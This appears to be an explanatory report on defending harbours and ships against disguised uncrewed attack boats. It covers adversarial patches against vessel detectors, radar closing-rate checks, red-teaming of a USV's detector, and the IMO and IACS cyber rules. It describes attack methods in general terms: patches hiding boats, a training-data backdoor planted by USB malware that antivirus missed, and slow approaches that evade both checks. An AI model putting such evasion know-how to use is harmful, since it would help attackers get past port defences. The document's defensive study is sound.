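On 12 June 2024 a white skiff five to seven metres long, carrying two mannequins, hit the stern of the bulk carrier *Tutor*. The attack killed one sailor, and the ship sank after further hits. A video described in TWZ's *First Look At Houthi Kamikaze Drone Boat That Struck Cargo Ship* shows the ship's guards watching the boat approach for about 30 seconds without acting. The security company Ambrey judged that the mannequins mattered because defenders are slower to fire on a boat if they think it will kill someone.

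A disguised boat can also pass as harmless under much longer observation. Cardash's *Houthi USV WBIED attacks targeting merchant ships in the Red Sea, Yemen* describes a blue wooden boat that fishermen found adrift and dragged ashore. It lay among other fishing boats for a month before villagers noticed wires coming out of the hull and bomb-disposal experts found the explosives.

In the Black Sea, attackers seem to rely more on being hard to see than on looking harmless. A NATO official told Cook that Russia and Ukraine had attacked 442 commercial vessels there in 2026 and that 40 civilians had died, though these totals don't separate attack boats from other weapons. Before the container ship *Contship Jet* sank in October, a French aircraft photographed a black uncrewed boat that analysts compared to known Russian military designs. Kyiv Post described a converted civilian jet ski found adrift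 near Istanbul with a camera turret and satellite antenna, but its civilian origin doesn't show that anyone meant it to pass as civilian traffic.

All the documented disguises were meant to fool people. There seems to be no public record of a disguise fooling a camera-based detector, but a detector trained on pictures of fishing skiffs could well classify a converted skiff as a fishing boat.

### Can a patch do the work of a disguise?

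An adversarial patch could in theory make a detector label a boat as harmless without anyone rebuilding the boat. Jon Reifschneider of Duke University tested this in *When appearance and motion disagree*, published in November 2026. Reifschneider trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels, 261 of which showed USVs. Before any attack, the detectors found 91–96% of the USVs in the test images taken from shore and classified 84–96% correctly.

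Each patch was a square on the lower hull, about a third as wide as the shorter side of the box around the boat. Its colours were printable, and the optimisation allowed for changes in distance, angle, blur, glare, spray and waves. Reifschneider added the patches digitally and attacked only boats whose box was at least 32 pixels on its shorter side. With NavEYE's wide-angle camera, a boat two metres high appears that tall only within about 100 metres. With a port camera's long lens, it would appear that tall from farther away, but the test conditions were still fairly favourable for a patch.

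| Attacker's knowledge | Boats hidden from the camera |
|---|---|
| White-box | 18% and 23%, depending on the detector |
| Grey-box (same family of detector) | 18–29% |
| Black-box (different type of detector) | 5–8% |

These rates come from only 33 to 37 images each, so the difference between the two white-box results (6 of 33 and 8 of 35) is not meaningful. The drop for the black-box attack is more believable, because attacks also transferred poorly between detectors in other ship experiments. Severe glare or spray raised the hiding rate by up to 22 percentage points, not counting boats that the glare or spray hid without a patch.

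None of the 420 attempts to give a USV a harmless label succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 1%. But the attempts reused the same few dozen images, so a rate of several percent is still possible. Reifschneider also tried only one way of making patches. In earlier research, Shapira and colleagues made a detector label cars as buses in over 90% of trials, both digital and physical. Smaller targets, scarce training images or different detectors might explain the difference, but Reifschneider's experiment didn't separate these causes.

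If a port checks that every radar track has a matching camera detection, a disguised boat is a more serious problem than a hidden one. A patch that hides a boat from the camera leaves an unmatched radar track, which sets off the alarm. A convincing fishing-boat hull doesn't set off the alarm because the camera still detects a boat, and this disguise requires no knowledge of the detector.

### Does it move like a fishing boat?

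Reifschneider therefore tested a defence that takes the camera's label as given and checks whether the radar track fits how a vessel of that class would move. The idea comes from PercepGuard, a system for self-driving cars that checks for objects whose movement doesn't fit their label, such as a "person" that moves like a car.

PercepGuard measures movement from the camera image, so an attack on the camera can corrupt both the label and the evidence used to check it. In its original tests, it caught 99% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. *FlyTrap* (2025), which presents an attack on camera-based target tracking, reports that PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of cases. That is below its false-alarm rate, so an alarm did not indicate an attack. Radar avoids this weakness because a pattern on the hull doesn't change the radar track, so a boat disguised as a fishing boat would also have to move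 like one.

Reifschneider compared two simple checks. The *speed check* flags a boat that is too fast for its class. The *closing-rate check* uses the position of the site that the port wants to protect, such as a berth:

closing rate = (earlier distance to the site − later distance) / time between them

It flags a boat when

Q₉₀(closing rate) > limit for the boat's class

Q₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the closing rate over several minutes, so a single bad measurement is less likely to cause an alarm.

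The second check can be much stricter than the first. Many harmless motorboats go fast, so the speed limit has to be high enough to avoid flagging them constantly, but far fewer go fast towards one particular berth. If a motorboat is racing past the harbour, its distance to the berth soon stops shrinking.

Nobody has published radar tracks of real USV attacks that a model could learn from, so Reifschneider set the limits using harmless traffic alone, aiming for each check to flag about 5% of harmless encounters in a set of tracks set aside for this purpose. If the camera reports a class that has no set limit, or the track is too short, the check returns no result.

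### Joining a real voyage to a simulated attack

To test the checks, Reifschneider built attacks from one week of AIS data from the US coast in June 2023. The models of normal movement used 95,849 tracks from 13,174 harmless vessels. Before fitting these models, Reifschneider chose sites to protect at berths and anchored ships in five port regions.

Each test presents the defence with an ordinary boat that turns hostile partway through its voyage. The test starts with the recorded track of a harmless boat approaching one of these sites. At a chosen distance, the computer replaces the rest of the track with a simulated run towards the site. It adds realistic scatter to the simulated positions, speeds and courses, and keeps the irregular gaps between the original AIS reports.

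This design makes it possible to tell detections from lucky alarms. Any alarm before the switch counts as false, because the track up to that point records a real, harmless voyage.

The two checks flagged 96% and 99% of fast, direct runs by boats labelled as pleasure craft. When the boat slowed to below the speed limit for its class but still headed straight for the site, the closing-rate check flagged 94–95% of runs and the speed check about 12%. Even that 12% overstates the speed check's performance, because most of those alarms also occurred on the original harmless voyages.

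The figure is high partly because a boat heading straight for a site closes at its full speed, so a simulated run above the closing-rate limit will trigger the check once it has lasted long enough. The limit can also be set low enough to catch these runs without flagging most harmless traffic, which is the more informative finding. More elaborate statistical models did worse. The best caught about 80% of the same runs, and the others that used the site's position caught less than 11%.

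The check also relied less on the camera's label than the name "class–motion consistency" suggests. With the same closing-rate limit for every class, it still flagged 90–91% of these runs. The label also helped prevent alarms about ferries, which normally approach a berth quickly. Under the shared limit, 12 of 151 ferry encounters caused an alarm. A port whose camera can't classify distant boats might therefore keep most of the benefit, but with more alarms about ferries.

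### Forty-nine alarms per thousand boats

Reifschneider then ran both checks on harmless encounters that had not been used to set the limits, and counted an alarm if either check flagged the boat.

| Harmless traffic | Flagged in the test | Alarms per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| All vessels | 37 of 757 (4.9%) | 49 |
| Recreational craft | 31 of 253 (12.3%) | 123 |
| All other vessels | 6 of 504 (1.2%) | 12 |

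Pleasure boats made up a third of the encounters and caused more than four-fifths of the alarms. They are also the most plausible disguise for a fast attack boat, so a port can't solve the problem by ignoring them. Because the sample is small, the true alarm rate for pleasure boats could be anywhere from about 90 to 170 per 1,000 encounters.

The number of alarms operators must handle depends heavily on the port. At these rates, 300 encounters with pleasure boats on a summer Saturday would produce about 37 alarms, or three an hour over twelve hours. The same number of encounters with other vessels would produce about four. An *encounter* means one boat approaching one protected site, so a boat that passes several berths can count more than once. Boats that come close also set off more alarms than average. The harmless voyages used to create the simulated attacks all came fairly near a site,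 and the closing-rate check alone flagged 31% of them.

If one encounter in 10,000 were an attack, operators would see roughly 500 false alarms for each real one. These alarms might still be better than unaided watching. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014), 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians monitored security-camera footage, and 66% missed an obvious event in the part of the scene they were attending to. An alarm that points to one boat could help with such lapses. But Reifschneider's experiment included no operators, so it doesn't show how they would respond after hundreds of false alarms.

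The response to an alarm matters at least as much as the number of alarms. In December 2025 a merchant ship's security team exchanged fire with a small craft off Yemen. JMIC (2025) reported that the incident appeared to be a misunderstanding with local fishermen, and told lookouts to distinguish carefully between fishing and piracy. Gulf News' *Fishing community stunned by deadly US Navy shooting at sea* reported that in 2012 a US Navy ship off Dubai fired on a small motorboat, killing one man and badly injuring three others. American officials said the boat had ignored warnings. With false-alarm rates like those in the table, an alarm can justify pointing a camera at a boat or calling it by radio, but not shooting at it. Reifschneider likewise presents the checks as a way to decide which boats to look at first, not as a basis for stopping boats automatically.

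### How much warning is left?

Detection rates don't measure whether an alarm comes in time. In the simulations where the boat turned hostile latest, both checks flagged every run they could score, but the median warning time was zero minutes.

When fast runs began somewhat further out, but still fairly close to the site, the median warning across all classes was 2.3 minutes for the closing-rate check and 1.1 minutes for the speed check. Slower direct runs that began well outside the port left 15 to 21 minutes of warning. The checks need several minutes of track to assess a boat, so a sudden change of behaviour near the target leaves little data to assess.

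Two minutes might be enough to sound an alarm and move people away from the edge of a pier, but probably not to launch a patrol boat, identify the contact and stop it. Even half an hour may not be enough to save a ship. The French aircraft spotted the boats heading for the *Contship Jet* about 30 minutes before they struck, which gave all 18 crew members time to get off, but the ship still sank.

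Physical barriers can delay a disguised boat even if nobody recognises it as a threat. On 22 November 2026, Ukrainian uncrewed boats sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* at its berth in Benghazi. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, note that the port lacked basic barriers, whereas floating booms had stopped a Ukrainian boat at Sevastopol in 2023. But a working port has to open its booms for traffic, and someone must then decide which boats to let through.

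### Approaches that escape both checks

Each check catches some boats that the other misses, since a fast boat with a low closing rate can still fail the speed check. A boat that stays below both limits passes both checks, and in some of the simulations nearly all the boats that tried this succeeded. The boat does take longer to arrive than it would on a fast, direct approach. If it stops imitating harmless traffic at the last moment, the closing-rate check will usually detect it, but only a minute or less before it arrives.

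The extra time helps the defender only if something else is likely to expose the boat. A patrol might go alongside, or a guard might notice that the crew never move. If nobody looks closely, a slow boat does not stand out in a busy harbour. The wooden boat in Yemen spent a month in plain sight before anyone inspected it.

### From AIS tracks to a real harbour

The largest gap in the evidence is that the simulations used AIS data instead of radar. Each AIS report identifies its vessel, while a radar has to build each track from echoes and can lose a small boat among waves or split one boat into two tracks. But the AIS reports were often minutes apart, and radar updates much faster, so alarms might come sooner in practice. The AIS data also leave out small boats that don't carry AIS. These may move differently from the boats used to set the limits, and the false-alarm rate for them is unknown.

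Reifschneider also assumed that software would match every camera detection to the right radar track. NavEYE often failed to do this in narrow channels, and harbour approaches tend to be narrow and crowded. If a ferry's label ends up on an attack boat's track, the software will apply a ferry's limits to the attack boat.

There were few independent tests. The main set of 121 fast simulated attacks came from 56 recorded trips, and 104 of the attacks used the recreational label. The fishing boat results come from three trips and the sailing boat results from five, too few to support a conclusion about either class. The shortage of fishing trips matters because a fishing boat is the disguise documented in the Red Sea. All the traffic came from one week in June off one country, so the limits would need to be reset for another port and perhaps for another season.

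The simulated boats changed speed instantly and never weaved or adapted to the defence. There were no field trials of the patches or the checks, and no experiment measured how often a camera gives a disguised USV a harmless label. The 94–95% figure therefore applies only after the disguise has worked. It is useful for comparing the two checks, but it is not an estimate of how many attacks a port would stop.

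A sensible next step would be to record real boats with a shore camera and radar at the same time, which is Reifschneider's first priority for future work. A friendly crew could then steer a disguised boat towards a berth, which would test the camera label, the radar track and the operator's response together. Reifschneider released the evaluation software but withheld the trained detectors, the models of normal movement and the detailed patch designs, because they could help an attacker prepare to get a disguised boat past these checks.

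## How are these systems tested for security, and what do the rules require?

Developers usually test a detector on labelled images not used to train it and count its mistakes. This measures how well the detector handles ordinary traffic, but not how well it would withstand an attack. Researchers at the University of Plymouth have published a method for testing a vessel's AI by attacking it. The main international rules for civil ships mostly deal with conventional computer security or leave the choice of tests to each country. Crews may not compensate for these gaps in testing and regulation, because their training prepares them more for equipment that fails than for equipment that misleads them.

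### Why a good test score is not enough

A test score is an average over the images in the test set, but an attacker doesn't choose situations at random. Suppose a harbour camera's detector finds 950 of 1,000 test boats, and the 50 it misses are all the boats that approached with a low sun behind them. A random boat has a 5% chance of going undetected. A smuggler who learns of the weakness can approach with the setting sun behind him and go undetected nearly every time, without altering the boat or the model.

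Two formulas express the difference:

normal error = average of L(f(x), y)

error under attack = average of max L(f(a(x)), y), over all changes a in A

Here f is the detector, x a test image and y the correct answer, and L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as adding a patch of a certain size, and "max" means the most harmful change is used for each image. If A includes leaving the image alone, the error under attack can't be lower than the normal error. How much higher it is depends on A, so calling a detector "robust" means little unless the tester states what the attacker could do. Testers can't try every possible change, so they tend to underestimate the error under attack.

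Backdoors are especially hard to find with test images, because the images may not contain the trigger. Walter and colleagues cite an attack whose trigger is an ordinary object turned to an unusual angle. They also cite a proposed defence that checks the model's learned values, rather than its outputs, for signs of a backdoor.

### Attacking a boat's AI on purpose

*Red teaming* means having a friendly team attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. In 2023 Walter and colleagues published RED-AI, a five-step red-teaming checklist for AI systems, and tried it on the software that steers the USV *Bauza* when its remote link fails.

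The testers and the system's owner first agree on what the testers may attack, how they will limit damage and who will learn of any weaknesses they find.

The team then gathers information from public sources and internal documents to work out which attacks are plausible. On *Bauza*, it found the software had no defences against adversarial inputs and no second type of sensor to check the camera. The marine station did not list the software in its inventory, which could make later flaws harder to fix, and the team found no policy on attacks against AI.

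It also listed known flaws in common machine-learning software, two of them rated critical. Updates would fix most of the flaws, and most wouldn't affect the finished model. Some file formats for trained models can run hidden code when a developer opens them, so opening a downloaded detector could expose the developer's computer to attack.

In the evaluation step, the team carries out attacks and ranks them by how easy they are, what the attacker would gain and how much harm they would do.

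| Attack on *Bauza*'s detector | How far the team tested it | The team's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the training data | Triggered at sea on a smaller boat | One of the most effective |
| Adversarial patch | Added to an image by computer | One of the most likely |
| Altered pixels in the camera feed | Added to an image by computer | Works, but impractical at sea |
| Stealing the model through repeated queries | Assessed on paper only | Unlikely |

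Malware from a USB device planted the backdoor by editing training files on the computer that held them. Windows 11's antivirus software didn't detect the malware because it only edited those files, which doesn't resemble the typical virus behaviour that such software searches for.

The team also trained a network to find poisoned images. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The second figure would probably be much lower in practice, where poisoned images would be rarer. If half the test images were poisoned, the network must have flagged nearly 10% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned ones, it would find 71 of the poisoned images but also flag about 960 clean ones. A developer could check the thousand or so flagged images by hand, but would miss the other 29 poisoned ones.

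The last two steps are to report the weaknesses with suggested remedies, and to retest once the owner has made changes. Walter and colleagues left both out of their published account, so it doesn't show whether any remedy worked on *Bauza*. A small team found serious weaknesses in an undefended prototype, but a system with some defences would test the checklist better.

### What a test report should contain

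Anyone choosing between two detectors needs numbers as well as a list of weaknesses. An attack's success rate means little unless the tester reports what the attacker knew. In the simulated USV attacks described earlier, patches hid far fewer boats when the attacker didn't know the type of detector. The tester should also assume the attacker knows about any defence.

Tests should report separate success rates for hiding, relabelling and inventing a vessel. In the same study, white-box patches hid boats in 14 of 68 attempts, but none of 420 attempts gave a USV a harmless label. Combining these results would give a success rate of about 3%, which greatly understates the risk of hiding. Tests of a defence should also report its false-alarm rate alongside its detection rate, preferably for each type of vessel, because a defence could detect every attack by flagging every boat.

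Results from different sea conditions are easy to misread. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 boats in calm weather, but only 70 when they carry a patch. In heavy spray, it finds 60 without the patch and 50 with it. The patch hides 25 more boats in calm weather and only 10 more in spray, but an attacker using it has a 50% chance of getting through in spray, compared with 30% in calm weather. A port that looked only at the patch's effect would prepare for calm weather, even though attackers are more likely to get through in spray.

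The report should also distinguish physical attacks from edited images, and give a range of uncertainty based on the number of independent trials.

### What crews are trained to notice

Even a well-tested system will sometimes be wrong, and someone on watch has to notice the error. Two interview studies from the Georgia Institute of Technology suggest that crews are better prepared for breakdowns than for deception.

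Anna Raymaker and colleagues interviewed 21 mariners, some affiliated with the military, for *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (2025). When discussing physical security, all 21 mentioned dangers such as piracy or terrorism, but only three mentioned cyber threats. This is weak evidence that the others were unaware of cyber threats, since the question was about physical security.

Many of the mariners described their cybersecurity training as "boilerplate" that didn't reflect the risks on board, according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Find Training Gaps Impacting Maritime Cybersecurity Readiness*. The researchers recommend teaching navigation officers to recognise GPS spoofing, and running drills in which crews work without electronic systems.

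In the second study, *Batten the Hatches*, Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who had served or worked on US military ships, 15 of them with the Coast Guard. Sixteen had been in charge of a ship's watch. The interviews lasted about an hour and included three imagined emergencies: GPS spoofing in clear weather, loss of propulsion control in heavy traffic, and failure of all electronic navigation in a busy channel at night.

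Seventeen participants had taken the same annual online course, and 13 of the 20 called this training largely irrelevant to their work on board. Eighteen said their cyber training didn't distinguish office computers from systems such as propulsion and navigation. Secrecy makes better training harder to provide. One participant said that most information about cyber threats to ships is top secret, and that generally only the commanding officers of large cutters have the clearance to see it.

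In the imagined emergencies, participants made the ship safe before looking for a cause. They slowed down or headed for open water, prepared the anchor, called for more people and switched to backup systems. These steps should work well against jamming or a blank display, because the crew can see that something has failed, but a false position that looks normal gives the crew no reason to take them.

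When asked how they would recognise a cyberattack, 18 of the 20 respondents described obvious failures, and only six mentioned checking instruments against one another. Yet 12 named navigation equipment as one of the most significant weaknesses of a modern ship. In the spoofing scenario, six of the 16 who answered said they would look at details such as signal strength or the number of satellites. This is sensible, but convincing counterfeit signals might pass such a check.

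These numbers are not rates for the whole fleet, because half the participants came through the researchers' professional contacts, and participants described what they would do rather than being observed. Real crews may well do worse at recognising an attack, because a person answering questions about cybersecurity already suspects one.

The interviews also offer some evidence of over-reliance on displays. Five of the 16 participants were uncomfortable about sailing without GPS, and several thought that electronic navigation had weakened the traditional skills they would need as a backup, though the researchers didn't test those skills. One participant described new equipment on some cutters that photographs the night sky and works out the ship's position from the stars, a method that counterfeit radio signals can't affect.

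Both studies mainly concern conventional ship systems, so they give little idea of how a watchkeeper would react to a false contact that an AI detector displayed with 95% confidence.

### The code for autonomous ships

IMO adopted an international safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is non-mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). According to the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), it covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, but excludes warships and other government ships in non-commercial service. Most of the naval USVs described earlier therefore fall outside it.

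The chapters on system design and software call for robustness, cybersecurity, accurate data and thorough testing, but give each only a few sentences. The design chapter calls for measures against security and cyber risks, "including prevention of unauthorized access." Neither chapter mentions poisoned training data or sets a test for manipulated sensor input. The wording is so general that one national authority could reasonably read it as requiring such tests, while another might accept firewalls and passwords.

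The risk assessment provides a clearer basis for addressing counterfeit satellite signals. It should cover cyber incidents and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, and counterfeit signals fit the second category.

The Code also relies on a ship detecting when it has left the conditions it can operate in safely, at which point it should enter a predefined *fallback state*. But if an attacker deceives a sensor, its readings may still look normal, and then nothing triggers the fallback. A human master must always be able to intervene, though a master ashore may depend on the same sensors.

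At the same session, IMO adopted standards for VDES, the planned successor to AIS, under which equipment should be able to authenticate AIS messages. Authentication directly addresses one kind of false input, within the limits of signatures described earlier.

### The rules for ships' computers

Classification societies set technical standards for ships and check that ships meet them. Their international association, IACS, has two sets of cyber requirements, E26 and E27. Both are mandatory for passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages if the owner signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2024. They are only guidance for warships, fishing vessels and small cargo ships.

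E26, published as IACS's *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), applies to the whole ship. ABS's *IACS UR E26 and E27* (2023) lists 17 requirements, grouped under identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. The protection topics in the rules of Bureau Veritas (2024), a French classification society, are conventional computer security measures such as separate network zones, malware protection and control of remote access. GPS spoofing could arguably count as a cyber incident under E26's broad definition, since it is a hostile act that affects computers on board.

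IACS's *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), known as E27, applies to individual systems. It lists 41 capabilities, 30 for every system in scope and 11 more for systems that communicate with outside networks. They include passwords, activity logs, backups and protection against malware. None concerns training data or checks whether a physical signal is genuine.

The closest requirement is *input validation*, which means a system must check the form, length and content of certain data that arrives through an untrusted network. A counterfeit satellite signal arrives through an antenna instead, and the receiver turns it into a correctly formatted position.

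E27 is more useful against false radar data on the bridge network, because it requires systems to protect the integrity of the information they transmit. But the heading above that requirement limits its aim to protection against "casual or coincidental manipulation", while the laboratory attack on a commercial radar display assumed a well-resourced attacker. For navigation and radio equipment, classification societies may also accept another standard in place of E27's capabilities.

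In compliance testing, the supplier follows an approved procedure with expected results, and a surveyor witnesses or accepts the tests. This can confirm that a login system works, but unlike red teaming, it doesn't require anyone to search for unexpected ways around the login.

### What navies require

Navies set their own rules and don't publish all of them. Warships can have better conventional protection than merchant ships. One of Von Brock's participants, who had assessed both, called the difference between a modern Coast Guard cutter and a civilian ship "night and day".

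Some military rules address deception. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Those countermeasures could include camouflage or false signals, but the directive covers weapon systems and may not apply to a detector used only for surveillance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two research programmes: GARD, on defending models against deception, and SABER, which aims to build a red team for battlefield AI. Neither programme obliges a navy to test the detectors it buys.

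### Do perception models need tests of their own?

There is a good case for concentrating on conventional security. The backdoor in *Bauza*'s detector came from a USB device, and the false ships on the commercial radar display came from malware. *Understanding Cybersecurity on a Ship* (gHale, 2026) reports that attackers also reached the propulsion system of the supertanker *VL Prosperity* as it approached Texas in the summer of 2026. Access controls, malware protection and separate networks help against attacks like these, and surveyors already know how to check them. Testing every perception model would cost more, and the results could be out of date as soon as the developer retrained the model.

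However, conventional security can't stop attacks that don't require access to a ship's computers. A patterned hull, a towed reflector or a boat disguised as a fishing vessel can mislead the model through sensors that are working as designed. A ship could therefore pass every E27 test and still have a detector that a single painted panel can fool.

Proposals for stronger rules don't always address this problem. Raymaker and colleagues want a unified framework that also covers autonomous ships, but the basic controls they suggest, such as encryption and network separation, are conventional too. Air Freight News' *As ships under IACS UR E26·E27 enter the delivery stage* (2026) reports a warning from the security company CYTUR that ships may be left exposed if E26 and E27 compliance is limited to documents and manual checks. CYTUR sells maritime cybersecurity, so it has an interest in that conclusion.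 Its warning is also about cyberattacks in general.

Walter and colleagues suggest using RED-AI alongside conventional security tests, which seems the most sensible approach. How much testing a model needs could depend on what it controls. A detector that highlights ships for a watchkeeper may need only a modest test, while one that steers a boat without supervision should be tested at sea against adversarial patches, false contacts and spoofed positions.

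Countries could start attack tests without waiting for a new rule, because the MASS Code already makes a testing plan part of a ship's approval. IMO expected to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan how to gather experience with the Code, and to continue work on a mandatory version in 2028. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the deadline for adopting that version and 1 January 2032 as its planned entry into force. With results from attack tests before 2028, the drafters of the mandatory version could require something more specific than "robustness".
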